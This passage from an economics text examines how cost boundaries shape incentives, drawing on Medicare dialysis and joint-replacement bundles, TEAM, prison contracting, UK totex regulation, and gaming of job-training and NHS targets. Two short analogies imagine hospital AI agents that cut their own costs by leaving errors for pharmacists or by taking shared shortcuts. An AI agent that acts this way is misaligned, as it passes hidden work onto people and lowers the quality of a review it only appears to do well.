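Payment per service encourages the clinic to give both doses, and the narrow bundle discourages both. Only the wide bundle encourages the dose that is worth its price and discourages the other. But even the wide bundle counts only money, so the clinic would lose $100 on a dose that prevented no transfusions but gave patients the energy to climb the stairs.

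Wide bundles have drawbacks too. A small clinic that had to pay for its patients' hospital stays could go bankrupt after a few expensive cases.

### The dialysis bundle of 2011

In dialysis, a machine cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week. Nearly all these patients have anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. The main treatment is epoetin alfa, or EPO, which raises haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Patients who get too little EPO are exhausted and may need transfusions, while too much increases the risk of heart problems and death.

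*The Effect of Bundled Payments on Provider Behavior and Patient Outcomes* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2022) describes how Medicare used to pay dialysis facilities about $128 for each session and a separate amount for every dose of injectable drugs. One of those drugs, EPO, provided as much as 25 percent of revenue and up to 40 percent of profits at DaVita, the largest dialysis chain. In January 2011 Medicare combined the sessions and the injectable drugs, but not transfusions, into one payment, initially about $230 a session. As a result, each dose of EPO went from being a source of profit to being a cost for the facility.

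The average monthly dose fell by 49.4 percent from its peak. Pink Sheet (2012), a drug industry trade publication, reported that transfusions among dialysis patients were nearly 21 percent higher in September 2011 than a year earlier.

Some of the fall in doses could be a response to safety advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had warned about EPO in 2007, and in June 2011, six months into the bundle, it told providers to give only as much as patients needed to avoid transfusions. The timing suggests that payment mattered more. Providers had changed their doses little after the 2007 warning, and the sharp decline began in mid-2010, around when Medicare announced its final rules for the bundle and well before the FDA's 2011 advice.

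It is also hard to tell how lower doses affected patients, because doctors give more EPO to sicker people. In the raw data, patients on higher doses have lower haemoglobin and more transfusions, even though randomised trials have shown that the drug raises haemoglobin and reduces the need for transfusions.

Eliason and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing facilities at different altitudes. Patients at higher altitudes respond better to EPO and need less of it. Facilities near sea level therefore used more of the drug before 2011 and had more to save by cutting back afterwards. In records of about 460,000 patients from 2009 to 2012, the monthly dose at sea level fell by 1,400 units more than the dose at 1,000 feet. If nothing else affecting health changed differently by altitude at the same time, any matching difference in outcomes must come from the drug. The researchers found that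 doses at high- and low-altitude facilities had moved in parallel before the bundle, and that neither staffing nor patients' predicted risk of death shifted noticeably with altitude afterwards.

The researchers estimated that cutting a patient's monthly dose by 1,000 units raised the chance of a transfusion that month by 0.057 percentage points and lowered the chance of death by 0.013 points. In their most cautious comparison, the average monthly dose fell by 5,679 units, or 9.6 percent, after the bundle. This is much less than 49.4 percent because the comparison averages over two years and compares patients only with themselves. A fall of that size would raise the monthly transfusion rate, which had been about 2.5 percent, by about 0.33 percentage points, an increase of 13.0 percent. By the same calculation, deaths would fall by 4.2 percent and, with weaker statistical support, hospital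 stays for heart problems would fall by 3.5 percent.

Altitude helps to show how EPO affects patients, regardless of why doses changed, but it does not show whether the bundle or the new label caused the change. To settle that, Eliason and colleagues rely on the timing and on further checks, which they say rule out the label.

The bundle probably reduced deaths because the old payment had encouraged overuse of EPO, a dangerous drug, so an incentive to use less moved many patients towards a better dose. Facilities also cut doses more for the patients who benefited least from EPO (26.1 percent) than for those who benefited most (17.9 percent). In the low-benefit group, hospital stays for heart problems fell by 21.6 percent and the trend in transfusions did not change. The patients who benefited most had slightly more transfusions and deaths than before. If facilities had been giving the right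 doses before the bundle, the same incentive could have harmed patients on average.

The researchers also found that costs shifted from bundled care to care outside the bundle. Facilities paid for EPO but not for transfusions, so they made more money by treating anaemia with less EPO and more transfusions. They also used less injectable vitamin D, which was in the bundle, while more of their patients took cinacalcet, a pill that treats some of the same problems and that Medicare's separate drug insurance paid for. Medicare had foreseen such substitution and ruled that drugs used in place of bundled ones would not qualify for separate payment, but the rule had limited effect because the bundle covered only what the dialysis facility supplied.

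Other studies disagree about the effects on health. Eliason and colleagues cite work by Chertow and others that found the same abrupt fall in doses but no significant change in deaths or heart attacks. Healio's *Researchers identify outcomes of 2011 CMS bundled payment policy on anemia care* (2022) describes a study that covered a longer period. Transfusions rose by 8.34 per 1,000 people in April 2012 and then gradually fell. The share of patients with very low haemoglobin (under 9 grams per decilitre) grew from 5 percent in 2006 to 9 percent in 2016. Deaths, strokes and heart failure became less common after the policy change, but heart attacks became more common. The study could not separate the effects of the payment change from those of the new label, and general improvements in dialysis may account for part of the trend.

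In 2012 Medicare added a quality check that could cut a facility's payments by up to 2 percent if, for example, too many patients had haemoglobin levels outside set limits. Pink Sheet reported that patient groups and Amgen, the maker of EPO, opposed removing the lower limit on target haemoglobin because they expected more transfusions. Amgen had an obvious interest in higher doses, but a lower limit is also the natural safeguard when providers earn more by giving less of the drug.

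The US Government Accountability Office calculated that facilities used about 23 percent less of these drugs in 2011 than in 2007, and concluded that Medicare could reduce the bundled rate. The clinicians it interviewed said there was too little evidence to judge the effect on patients. The saving was visible within a year, but the effect on health was still in dispute a decade later. A hospital would create a similar boundary if it charged its review agent for computing power but not for the pharmacists' time. The agent could then save on computing by leaving more errors for the pharmacists to find.

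### The joint-replacement trial

Medicare pays a hospital a single amount for each stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis, treatment and severity of illness (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). This gives the hospital a reason to control the cost of the stay but not the cost of the care that follows. For example, sending a patient to a nursing facility after a knee replacement is convenient for the hospital, and Medicare pays for it separately.

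In April 2016 Medicare introduced Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement, a programme that redefined the episode of care for hip, knee and ankle replacements to run from the operation until 90 days after the patient left hospital. Hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities still billed as before, but Medicare compared the total spending on each episode with a target. Hospitals could earn a bonus if spending was below the target or face a penalty if it was above, although Medicare charged no penalties in the first year.

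Medicare chose the participating areas by lottery, which removes most of the confounding found in the dialysis studies. Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018) analysed the programme's first nine months in *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement*. Of 196 metropolitan areas, the lottery assigned 75 to the programme and 121 to a control group. According to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, the programme covered only 67 of the 75 in practice. In the control areas, 33.7 percent of patients went from hospital to a nursing facility or similar institution, compared with 30.8 percent in the areas assigned to the programme. Chance alone would rarely produce this difference.

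Finkelstein and colleagues found no significant difference in total Medicare spending per episode. The hospitals had changed the decision they could most easily control, but in the first months this saved too little to detect.

Barnett and others (2019) followed the programme for two years and compared changes since 2015 in the two groups of areas. Spending per episode on institutions, mainly hospitals and nursing facilities, fell by $812 more in the programme areas, or about 3 percent, mostly because fewer patients were discharged to institutions. Medicare saved less than this because it also paid bonuses to hospitals that beat their targets. The programme did not significantly affect the complication rate. The share of operations on high-risk patients did not change significantly either, so there was no sign that hospitals were turning away expensive patients.

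The different boundaries probably explain some of the contrast with dialysis. A dialysis facility that gave too little EPO did not pay for the resulting transfusion, but a hospital that sent a frail patient home too early had the cost of any readmission within 90 days counted against it. Many patients may also have recovered just as well at home. Billing records don't show whether everyone was equally well off, because they omit the hours that relatives spent helping patients wash and walk.

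The trial also showed what can happen when providers choose whether a boundary applies to them. Medicare had planned five years of compulsory participation, but it unexpectedly made the programme voluntary for half of the hospitals. According to Eliason and colleagues, Einav and others found that hospitals were more likely to stay if they could earn more without changing anything, or if they had already changed their behaviour a great deal. The voluntary version paid hospitals bonuses for costs that were low anyway, and Einav and others calculated that it left society worse off than no programme.

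Evidence from other bundles has the same problem, because hospitals that volunteer differ from those that do not. Earlier studies of voluntary programmes for joint replacement found lower costs with no meaningful difference in quality. For spinal surgery, patients at participating hospitals had more readmissions and repeat operations. Neither result reliably shows what a compulsory bundle would do.

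### Drug plans that pay for hospital stays and drug plans that do not

Americans on Medicare can get drug insurance in two main ways. A stand-alone plan covers only drugs, and Medicare itself pays for hospital and medical care. An integrated plan is run by a private insurer that receives a fixed amount per person and covers hospital care, doctors and drugs. If a pill for diabetes or high blood pressure prevents a hospital stay, an integrated plan keeps the saving, but a stand-alone plan pays for the pill without getting any of the saving.

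Starc and Town (2020), in *Externalities and Benefit Design in Health Insurance*, compared plans that cover both drugs and medical care with plans that cover only drugs. The integrated plans had more generous drug coverage, and their members used more drugs. The difference came from drugs that treat chronic conditions and reduce other medical spending. This fits the plans' incentives, since only integrated plans pay for that other care and benefit from the savings.

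People choose their plans, so the members of integrated and stand-alone plans may differ in health or habits. To account for this, Starc and Town modelled how insurers design coverage when customers know more about their own health than the insurer does. They found that differences in who pays for medical care could explain the gap in coverage. In their simulations, the incentives created by paying for medical care shaped coverage about as much as customers' private information did.

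*Strategic Formulary Design in Medicare Part D Plans* (Lavetti and Simon, 2018) examines formularies, the lists of drugs a plan covers and what patients pay for each. The insurer writes the formulary, so it is better evidence of the insurer's incentives than the amount of medicine members take. Integrated plans gave better coverage to drugs that can reduce medical costs. They also designed their formularies to attract people who were profitable on the medical side. A stand-alone plan has no such motive because it does not share in the profit or loss on a member's hospital care.

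The wider boundary therefore improved decisions about prevention but distorted decisions about which people to cover. An insurer that bears all of a person's costs has good reason to pay for prevention, but equally good reason to prefer people who will cost less than their risk-adjusted payment. To get the benefits of a wide boundary, an insurer needs either better risk adjustment or limits on the provider's ability to choose its patients.

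### Why insurers carve out mental health care

Some American employers and public programmes use a behavioural-health carve-out, which removes mental health and addiction treatment from the general health plan and gives it to a specialist company. The company often receives a fixed amount per member and must provide or pay for treatment out of that amount.

One reason to carve out mental health care is that a specialist company can build a network of therapists and psychiatrists and judge which treatments a patient needs, while a general insurer may have few staff who can. Another is that a separate budget protects spending on therapy. In a shared budget, therapy competes with surgery and cancer drugs, whose results are easier to see, and under the multitask model, spending will drift towards what managers can measure.

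Competition between health plans is a less obvious reason for carve-outs. People with serious mental illness tend to be expensive to insure, so a plan known for good psychiatric care will attract costly members. Every plan therefore has a reason to offer slightly worse psychiatric care than its rivals. An employer that carves out mental health care for all its staff removes this incentive, because everyone gets the same mental health cover whichever general plan they choose.

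The disadvantage is that each side can save money by passing patients to the other. The specialist company pays for therapy, but if a family doctor treats the same patient with antidepressants, the general plan may have to pay for the visits and the pills. The general plan can save by classifying a problem as psychiatric. Some patients also lose out even when nobody is trying to shift costs. Someone with diabetes and untreated depression may stop taking insulin and end up in hospital, at the general plan's expense. The specialist company could have prevented this but has no financial reason to try.

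An insurer can reduce the problem by making the specialist company pay part of some medical costs, such as its patients' emergency visits, or by having both sides pay for drugs. Both remedies make the company responsible again for some of the costs that the carve-out had excluded, which brings back some of the risk it had avoided.

Limiting risk is the most common reason for smaller carve-outs. A hospital can control how long patients stay in a nursing facility, but not how many of them have haemophilia. Charging the hospital for clotting drugs would discourage it from treating those patients and would not make care more efficient.

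### The boundary of TEAM

Medicare's newest compulsory bundle has a wide boundary and many carve-outs. The Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) runs from 1 January 2026 to the end of 2030. It covers heart bypasses; hip, knee and ankle replacements; repairs of broken hips and thighs; spinal fusions; and major bowel surgery. According to Milliman, a consultancy, Medicare selected 188 of 803 eligible areas, each of which had a 20 to 50 percent chance of selection.

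CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the rules as of April 2026. An episode covers the surgery and the 30 days after the patient leaves hospital. It includes doctors' fees, readmissions, nursing facilities, rehabilitation, home care, laboratory tests, equipment and drugs that clinicians administer. Medicare excludes readmissions for certain causes that are unlikely to be related to the operation, including some cancers and injuries. It also excludes haemophilia clotting drugs and its extra payments for some new technologies, so hospitals have no reason under TEAM to avoid a promising new device or to consider whether it is worth its price.

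As in the joint-replacement programme, providers bill as usual and Medicare later compares the total with a target. Medicare sets the target by taking three earlier years of spending on the same type of operation across the hospital's region, projecting it forward, and subtracting 1.5 or 2 percent as its own saving. Using regional spending avoids giving hospitals a lower target the year after they cut their own costs. However, a hospital whose costs were already low for its region can earn money without changing anything, as some did in the joint-replacement programme. Participation is compulsory, so expensive hospitals cannot leave to avoid the comparison.

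Risk adjustment raises or lowers the target according to the patient's age, the number of serious conditions on record in the previous 180 days, signs of poverty, conditions relevant to the operation, and features of the hospital such as its size. Medicare estimates the effect of each factor from past episodes, fixes these estimates before the year begins, and then applies them to the patients the hospital treated. If a patient lives alone and will need a nursing facility but the records do not show this, the hospital bears the extra cost.

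Hospitals have already complained about the limits of this method. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), reports that some commenters objected when Medicare proposed to add three new categories of spinal fusion. They argued that these operations were so complex and costly that the targets would penalise the specialist centres that perform them, but Medicare still added the categories.

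The rules also limit how much of an overspend the hospital bears. Medicare caps the spending it counts for any episode at the 99th percentile for the region, so one very expensive case cannot ruin a hospital's results. Hospitals with fewer than 31 operations of a given type in the three earlier years cannot lose money on that type. The overall limits depend on which of three tracks a hospital is in.

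| Track | Who can use it | Most a hospital can gain | Most it can lose | Effect of quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All hospitals in 2026; those with many low-income patients until the end of 2028 | 10% | Nothing | Up to 10% of a gain |
| 2 | Hospitals with many low-income patients, rural hospitals and some others, from 2027 | 5% | 5% | Up to 10% of a gain or 15% of a loss |
| 3 | All hospitals; compulsory for most from 2027 | 20% | 20% | Up to 10% of a gain or a loss |

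Quality scores are supposed to stop hospitals from saving money by giving too little care. In 2026 they cover readmissions, a group of safety problems, and patients' own reports after hip and knee replacements. From 2027 Medicare will replace that safety group with falls that cause injury, breathing failure after surgery, and deaths among surgical patients with complications. Most of these measures use data that hospitals already report on a wider group of patients. This saves paperwork, but anything that happens only to TEAM patients has less effect on the scores.

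The small size of the quality adjustment is a more serious weakness. Suppose a hospital in Track 3 performs 200 operations with a total target of $5 million, spends $4.8 million, and gains $200,000. Its quality scores can change that gain by no more than $20,000. If the hospital saved another $50,000 by giving patients less care than they need, its gain before adjustment would be $250,000, and it would keep $225,000 even with the worst possible scores. If it spent exactly the target amount, its quality scores would not affect its payment from TEAM.

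Hospitals have other reasons to avoid poor care. Under the bundle, they bear the cost of complications treated within 30 days, and Medicare has separate penalties for excess readmissions and for conditions patients acquire in hospital. Doctors also care about their patients. But the TEAM adjustment alone is a weak safeguard against harm that appears late or does not lead to a bill.

Medicare tries to address what happens after day 30 by requiring hospitals to refer every patient to a primary care provider before discharge. The hospital doesn't have to book an appointment, and the patient doesn't have to go to one. For a patient without a regular doctor, a list of local practices or a telephone number is enough. Medicare can easily audit whether the hospital made the referral, but a referral is weak evidence that anyone looked after the patient.

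Nobody yet knows how well TEAM works, because Medicare will not start settling accounts for 2026 until about the middle of 2027. CMS projects savings of about $368 million over five years, according to HFMA.

Medicare is extending the joint-replacement programme, under the name CJR-X, to nearly all hospitals outside TEAM, which may allow a direct test of episode length. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that CMS postponed the start from October 2027 to January 2028 because hospitals said they needed more time. CMS justifies the expansion by saying there is strong evidence that the original programme saved money and maintained quality, a more confident claim than the first-year trial results support.

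CJR-X will keep the 90-day episode, while TEAM counts only 30 days for the same operations. HFMA notes that CMS wants to compare the outcomes. A longer episode makes the hospital responsible for more of the consequences of its decisions, including infections that develop slowly, but also for more events unrelated to the surgery. If a CJR-X patient has another operation at a TEAM hospital during the 90 days, the first hospital's episode includes the cost.

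If hospitals under the shorter episode save money by delaying care until after day 30, spending between days 31 and 90 should be higher for their patients than for similar patients in CJR-X. This comparison will be less reliable than one based on the original lottery, because some hospitals volunteered for TEAM and the two programmes differ in more than episode length. Researchers can still use it to look for costs just after day 30, as long as Medicare keeps records of spending that no longer affects the hospital's payment.

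## Cost boundaries in public contracts, utilities and targets

Medicare can redraw its bundles because providers send in bills that show what each patient cost. A government that hires a company to run a prison has less information. It cannot write everything it means by a well-run prison into the contract, and the company keeps whatever it saves while meeting the contract's terms.

### Contracting out when quality is hard to specify

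Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a contractor to run a service and when it should use its own employees. In their model, a manager puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. Improving quality is worth β(i), net of any extra running costs. All these effects are non-contractible because neither side could prove them to a court.

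Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The best level of cost-cutting effort for society is where the savings from a little more effort equal the cost of that effort plus the value of the lost quality, so c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The best level of effort on quality is where β′(i) = 1.

A contractor that controls the prison can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, so it cuts too far, to the point where c′(e) = 1. It profits from improving quality only if the government agrees to a higher price. The model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor stops improving quality too early, at ½β′(i) = 1.

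An employee needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality, so any quality lost to a cost cut reduces what the employee gains from it. But the government can replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on the employee staying, the employee gets half of that share. The employee therefore increases effort only until (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 for costs and (λ/2)β′ = 1 for quality, which is too little effort on both.

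For example, let c(e) be 4√e, β(i) be 4√i and λ be ½, and suppose each pound saved costs the public a fixed amount in lost quality. The table gives the results in millions of pounds. The net gain is savings plus the change in quality, minus effort.

| Quality lost per £1 saved | Contractor: savings | Contractor: change in quality | Contractor: net gain | Employee: savings | Employee: change in quality | Employee: net gain |
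|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 8.0 | +3.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 | +1.8 | 3.2 |
| 50p | 8.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 2.2 |
| 90p | 8.0 | −3.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | +1.8 | 1.8 |

The contractor saves the same £8 million in every row because it ignores the damage. When the damage is 50p, the contractor delivers lower quality than the employee but is still the better choice, because the savings are worth more than the difference in quality, so evidence that a private service is worse is not enough to decide who should run it.

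Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower under a contractor than under public provision, while quality can be higher or lower. The contractor is clearly better when cutting costs does little harm to quality, or when there is little to cut and government employees have weak incentives to improve anything. Public provision is better when the quality lost to cost cutting nearly cancels the savings, and either quality improvements are unimportant or employees have almost as much reason as a contractor to pursue them. Like the fixed wage for unmeasured tasks, public provision works by weakening an incentive that would otherwise misdirect effort.

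The model leaves out cuts that do more damage than they save, such as not training guards. Including them would strengthen the case for public provision.

Rubbish collection is suitable for contracting out because a poorly maintained lorry does the public little harm. Cost-cutting on weapons could do serious damage, but they are also suitable because the government can write performance requirements and test the product against them. Competition also helps if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues think this makes a strong case for letting parents choose among private schools paid with public vouchers, though critics fear that such schools would avoid children who are expensive to teach. The case is weaker for hospitals because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has saved money by leaving out care.

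Politics can also affect how much a government privatises. Officials who take bribes may privatise too much, because a contract is worth more to whoever gets it than a government job they can be dismissed from, while officials who trade public jobs for votes may privatise too little.

### What prison contracts leave open

When Hart and colleagues wrote, private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner than public ones. Labour made up about two-thirds of the cost, and public guards earned roughly 15 percent more than private guards, so the wage gap accounts for most of the difference. Critics disputed the comparison because private prisons seemed to receive somewhat less violent prisoners.

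Contracts can cover a good deal of prison life. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions, 38 of them mandatory. Its food standards covered calories, the number of meals and the time between them. Many other standards required only that a prison have a written policy, whatever it said. The mandatory standard on force allowed guards to use it in self-defence, to protect others or property, and to prevent escapes, but "only as a last resort". A Tennessee contract with the Corrections Corporation of America required a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience, and this requirement applied only during the first year. The company therefore had most freedom over who the guards were and when they used force, which largely determine whether a prison is safe.

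Tennessee compared that company's prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state still judged all three to be of very high quality and played down the figures because the prisons might have recorded incidents differently. Three prisons are too few to settle whether private prisons are worse than public ones. Hart and colleagues also cite a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico that favoured the private one.

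The New Jersey detention centre that ESMOR ran for the US immigration service was a clearer failure. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but still allowed ESMOR to employ former warehouse guards. After a riot in June 1995, government inspectors found that ESMOR had too few staff and had not given guards the training that the contract required. Better drafting could have stopped ESMOR from hiring warehouse guards, but the training requirement was already in the contract and needed an official willing to enforce it.

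Hart and colleagues conclude that the case against private prisons is plausible, especially for maximum-security prisons, where guards prevent violence largely by threatening force. They do not claim to have measured the damage to quality, and they call their evidence "shreds".

Private prisons typically receive a daily fee for each occupied bed, so the company loses revenue when a prisoner leaves early. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2020) used sudden changes in prison capacity in Mississippi to separate the effect of private prisons from differences among prisoners. Prisoners in private prisons served 90 more days than those in public prisons, which used up half of the savings from contracting out. The extra time had no apparent effect on reoffending.

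Private prison companies record misconduct, and the state decides who gets parole. According to Wisconsin School of Business' *Do Private Prisons Distort Justice*, an article on Mukherjee's research, prisoners in private facilities received twice as many infractions as those in public ones, and the state parole board considers infractions when deciding on early release. The figures do not show whether guards wrote up more minor offences or whether worse-run prisons had more misconduct. Either would keep prisoners in longer at the state's expense.

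### Building and running as one job

A government that wants a new prison can hire one company to build it and another to run it, or give both jobs to one company. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) adapts the contracting model to this choice. The builder can make two kinds of investment that the contract does not specify. A productive investment, such as an airier building, makes the prison both better and cheaper to run. The other kind lowers both running costs and quality. Hart's example is an electric fence, which lets the operator employ fewer guards but may not be what the government had in mind.

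When separate contracts cover building and running a prison, the builder gains nothing from lower running costs and puts up the cheapest building the contract allows. A builder who will also run the prison, or pay someone else to run it, keeps the savings and so invests in changes that cut running costs, whether they improve or harm quality. Neither arrangement makes the builder account for an investment's effect on quality.

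| Change | Saving in running costs | Effect on quality | Worth making? | Builder only | Builder who also operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider corridors | £1.5m | +£1.0m | Yes | Does not make it | Makes it |
| Better daylight | £0.8m | +£1.0m | Yes | Does not make it | Does not make it |
| Electric fence | £1.3m | −£0.6m | No | Does not make it | Makes it |

Bundling gets the corridors built but also the fence. It does nothing for daylight, whose benefits go mostly to the prisoners and staff.

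Bundling is better when the government can describe the service well or has good measures of performance, because it can then forbid or penalise the fence. Separate contracts are better when the government can describe the building well but not the service, because it can order the corridors and the builder has no reason to add the fence. Hart tentatively suggests separate contracts for prisons and schools, because their buildings are fairly simple to specify. Hospitals may suit bundling, because the building is complex and the government may find it easier to measure how patients are treated.

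Supporters of bundling sometimes say it lets the government leave out the details of the building and pay only for the service. Hart warns this may give the builder room to cut back on productive investment as well, which could outweigh the gain from bundling. He also rejects the popular argument that private companies can finance such projects more cheaply, noting that few borrowers are safer than a government that can raise taxes. Hart calls his model very preliminary and offers no data to test it.

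Medicare's wide health-care bundles also make one party pay for the later costs of its decisions. Unlike a gloomy cell, though, a readmission produces a bill. If the hospital had one AI agent collect trial data and another write the review, the first agent would have no reason to record anything that only made the second agent's work easier. A joint score would give it a reason, but would also reward shortcuts that saved both agents work and left errors in the review.

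### Capital spending and running costs

Electricity and gas networks are local monopolies, so a regulator limits what they can charge. Regulators have usually let a company recover running costs, such as repairs, from customers as it incurs them. Capital spending, such as new cables, has instead been added to a regulatory asset base, which customers pay off over decades with a return on top. If a company can raise money for less than that return, it profits from having more assets.

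In Britain, the rules on savings added to the problem. According to Frontier Economics' *Total expenditure frameworks* (2017), a report for Australia's energy market commission, companies kept all of a saving in running costs but only 40 percent of a saving in capital spending. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, also examined running costs more closely than capital spending, which it considered more important for reliability.

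Suppose a company has an allowance of £10 million to repair a cable, but could replace it for £12 million with the same result. The company keeps whatever it saves on repairs and bears 40 percent of any capital overspending. If it replaces the cable, it keeps the £10 million and pays £4.8 million towards the new one, so it gains £5.2 million by choosing the more expensive option. Its customers pay the remaining £7.2 million. A company could get a similar benefit by recording repairs as capital spending, without changing its work.

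Ofgem responded by setting one allowance for total expenditure, or "totex", and giving each company the same share of any saving or overspend, whatever it spends the money on. If that share is 50 percent, replacing the cable costs the company £1 million more than repairing it. Ofgem still uses this method. Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, reports that Ofgem's new price controls keep the sharing factors at 39 percent for gas transmission and 50 percent for gas distribution.

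Even with equal sharing, companies still have a reason to enlarge their asset base, so regulators also set a capitalisation rate, the part of total spending that is added to the asset base. ARERA's *Methodology review*, prepared for Italy's energy regulator, distinguishes "fast money", which companies recover like running costs, from "slow money", which they recover like capital. With a capitalisation rate of 70 percent, £7 million of every £10 million becomes slow money, whether the company spent it on cables or repair crews.

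### What the single allowance achieved

Frontier Economics reported in 2017 that companies and commentators generally accepted that Ofgem had removed any material incentive to favour capital in electricity networks. This is evidence of expert opinion, not a measurement of what companies would have built under the old rules. The consultancy added that the old division could return because Ofgem still compared individual types of cost separately when it set allowances, so a company could once again gain by moving money from one type to another.

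The evidence from water companies in England and Wales is less encouraging. Their regulator, Ofwat, adopted a single allowance for running and capital costs in its 2014 price review after concluding that companies favoured capital spending. Frontier Economics' *Cost Modelling Under the Supervisory Approach* (2025) calls it debatable whether companies had this bias and finds limited evidence that the change affected their behaviour. The Cunliffe review of the water industry has since recommended separate, protected allowances for running costs and for maintaining assets. Companies can easily save on maintenance when it shares an allowance with everything else, because a pipe left unreplaced this year may not burst for another ten. Separate allowances would protect maintenance, but Frontier Economics expects that comparing running costs on their own would strengthen the incentive to cut them.

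CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018) evaluated RIIO, Ofgem's wider system, which combined the single allowance with eight-year price controls and rewards for good service. Most companies expected to spend less than their allowances. They had also generally improved on their targets, including those for reliability and customer satisfaction, so the savings did not seem to come from neglecting those targets. CEPA, a consultancy working for Ofgem, had only two to four years of data, did not verify it independently, and called its findings provisional.

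CEPA also found that part of the companies' profit had little to do with performance. Gas distributors expected to underspend by about £2.1 billion over eight years, including nearly £1.4 billion on replacing old iron pipes. The safety regulator had just given them more freedom over which pipes to replace, but Ofgem had based the allowances on the older, more expensive approach. After four years, the distributors had done 2 percent less work than expected and spent about 20 percent less.

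Some of the companies had started with narrow pipes, which were cheap to replace and could also remove more risk according to the model Ofgem used to set targets. All were on course to meet those targets, and two had already passed their targets for the whole eight years. CEPA noted that starting with narrow pipes was arguably a sensible response to the new freedom, but it left the more expensive pipes for the next price control. If Ofgem then raised allowances to cover those pipes, customers would pay for the expensive work twice. CEPA recommended that Ofgem set the next allowances as if the companies had done the mix of work it originally assumed.

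Outdated targets were another source of profit. Ofgem rewarded electricity distributors for reducing power cuts, but it based the targets on data up to 2012/13, for a price control that began in 2015. By then several distributors were already beating the targets. The distributors earned about £185 million a year from the scheme, roughly 3.5 percent of their allowed revenue. Customers had fewer and shorter power cuts, but they may have paid twice for some of the improvement, because the basic allowance could already include the equipment that made the network more reliable.

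Gas distributors also earned about 0.7 percentage points of extra return a year through luck, because the prices of labour and materials rose less than Ofgem had forecast. For the next round, CEPA advised predicting how companies would behave under all the rules together and, before the rules took effect, having a team look for ways to exploit them.

### Job-training centres and the date of exit

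Public agencies can also face narrow boundaries without a profit motive. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the US government paid local agencies to train people on low incomes and gave extra money to agencies that met performance standards. An important early measure was the share of people who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. Agencies had some control over that day because they could keep people enrolled for up to 90 days after their training ended.

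Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, show how agencies used this freedom. They tended to record an exit promptly when someone found work and to wait when someone had not. Because the accounting year ended on 30 June, they could also choose which year some exits counted toward. Suppose the standard is 60 percent, and 63 of the 100 people who have left so far had jobs. If ten others have finished training without finding work, the agency can record five of those exits in June and the other five in July, and still reach 60 percent this year. If only 50 of the 100 had jobs, the agency will miss the standard anyway, so it makes sense to record all ten in June to keep them from lowering next year's rate.

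Courty and Marschke found that managing trainees' exit dates was associated with smaller benefits from training. Staff who spent time on exit dates had less time to help people find work.

Critics also expected agencies to choose applicants who would have found jobs anyway, but the evidence is mixed. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) found signs of this in Tennessee, while Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) found that case workers at a Texas centre favoured the people who were hardest to employ, despite the standards. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) concluded that such selection made little difference to the programme's overall efficiency. The more basic fault they found was that the measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-run effect on participants, so an agency could follow the rules honestly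 and still put its effort into the wrong people or the wrong training.

The government later measured employment and earnings about three months after exit, instead of employment on the day of exit. This made manipulating the exit date less useful, but the new measure still could not show what would have happened without the training.

### English hospital and ambulance targets

From 2001 the British government rated English hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets. Managers of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) argue in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that such a system assumes that a measured part can stand for the whole, and that nobody will game the measurement.

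Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had altered recorded response times to bring them under the limit. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also varied, from fewer than 10 percent to more than 50 percent. A patient who waits nine minutes for an ambulance is only slightly worse off than one who waits eight, but only the eight-minute response met the target.

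In emergency departments, almost all patients had to leave or move to a ward within four hours. The four hours began only when a patient entered the department, so some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. The worst documented harm came from a target for new appointments. Bristol Eye Hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

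Measured waiting times improved, and much of the improvement seems to have been real. The National Audit Office reported that 23 percent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department in 2002, compared with 5.3 percent between April and June 2004. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime, and found that the policy reduced long waits for planned treatment in England. Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for the expected side effects of the four-hour target across English hospitals and found none. Their result counts against assuming that every gain on a target comes from gaming or neglect, though it does not rule out harm in individual hospitals or under other targets.

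Bevan and Hood favour keeping targets, with better auditing and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure, so that managers cannot safely neglect everything else.

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Boundary | Behaviour rewarded | Behaviour ignored | Remedy tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
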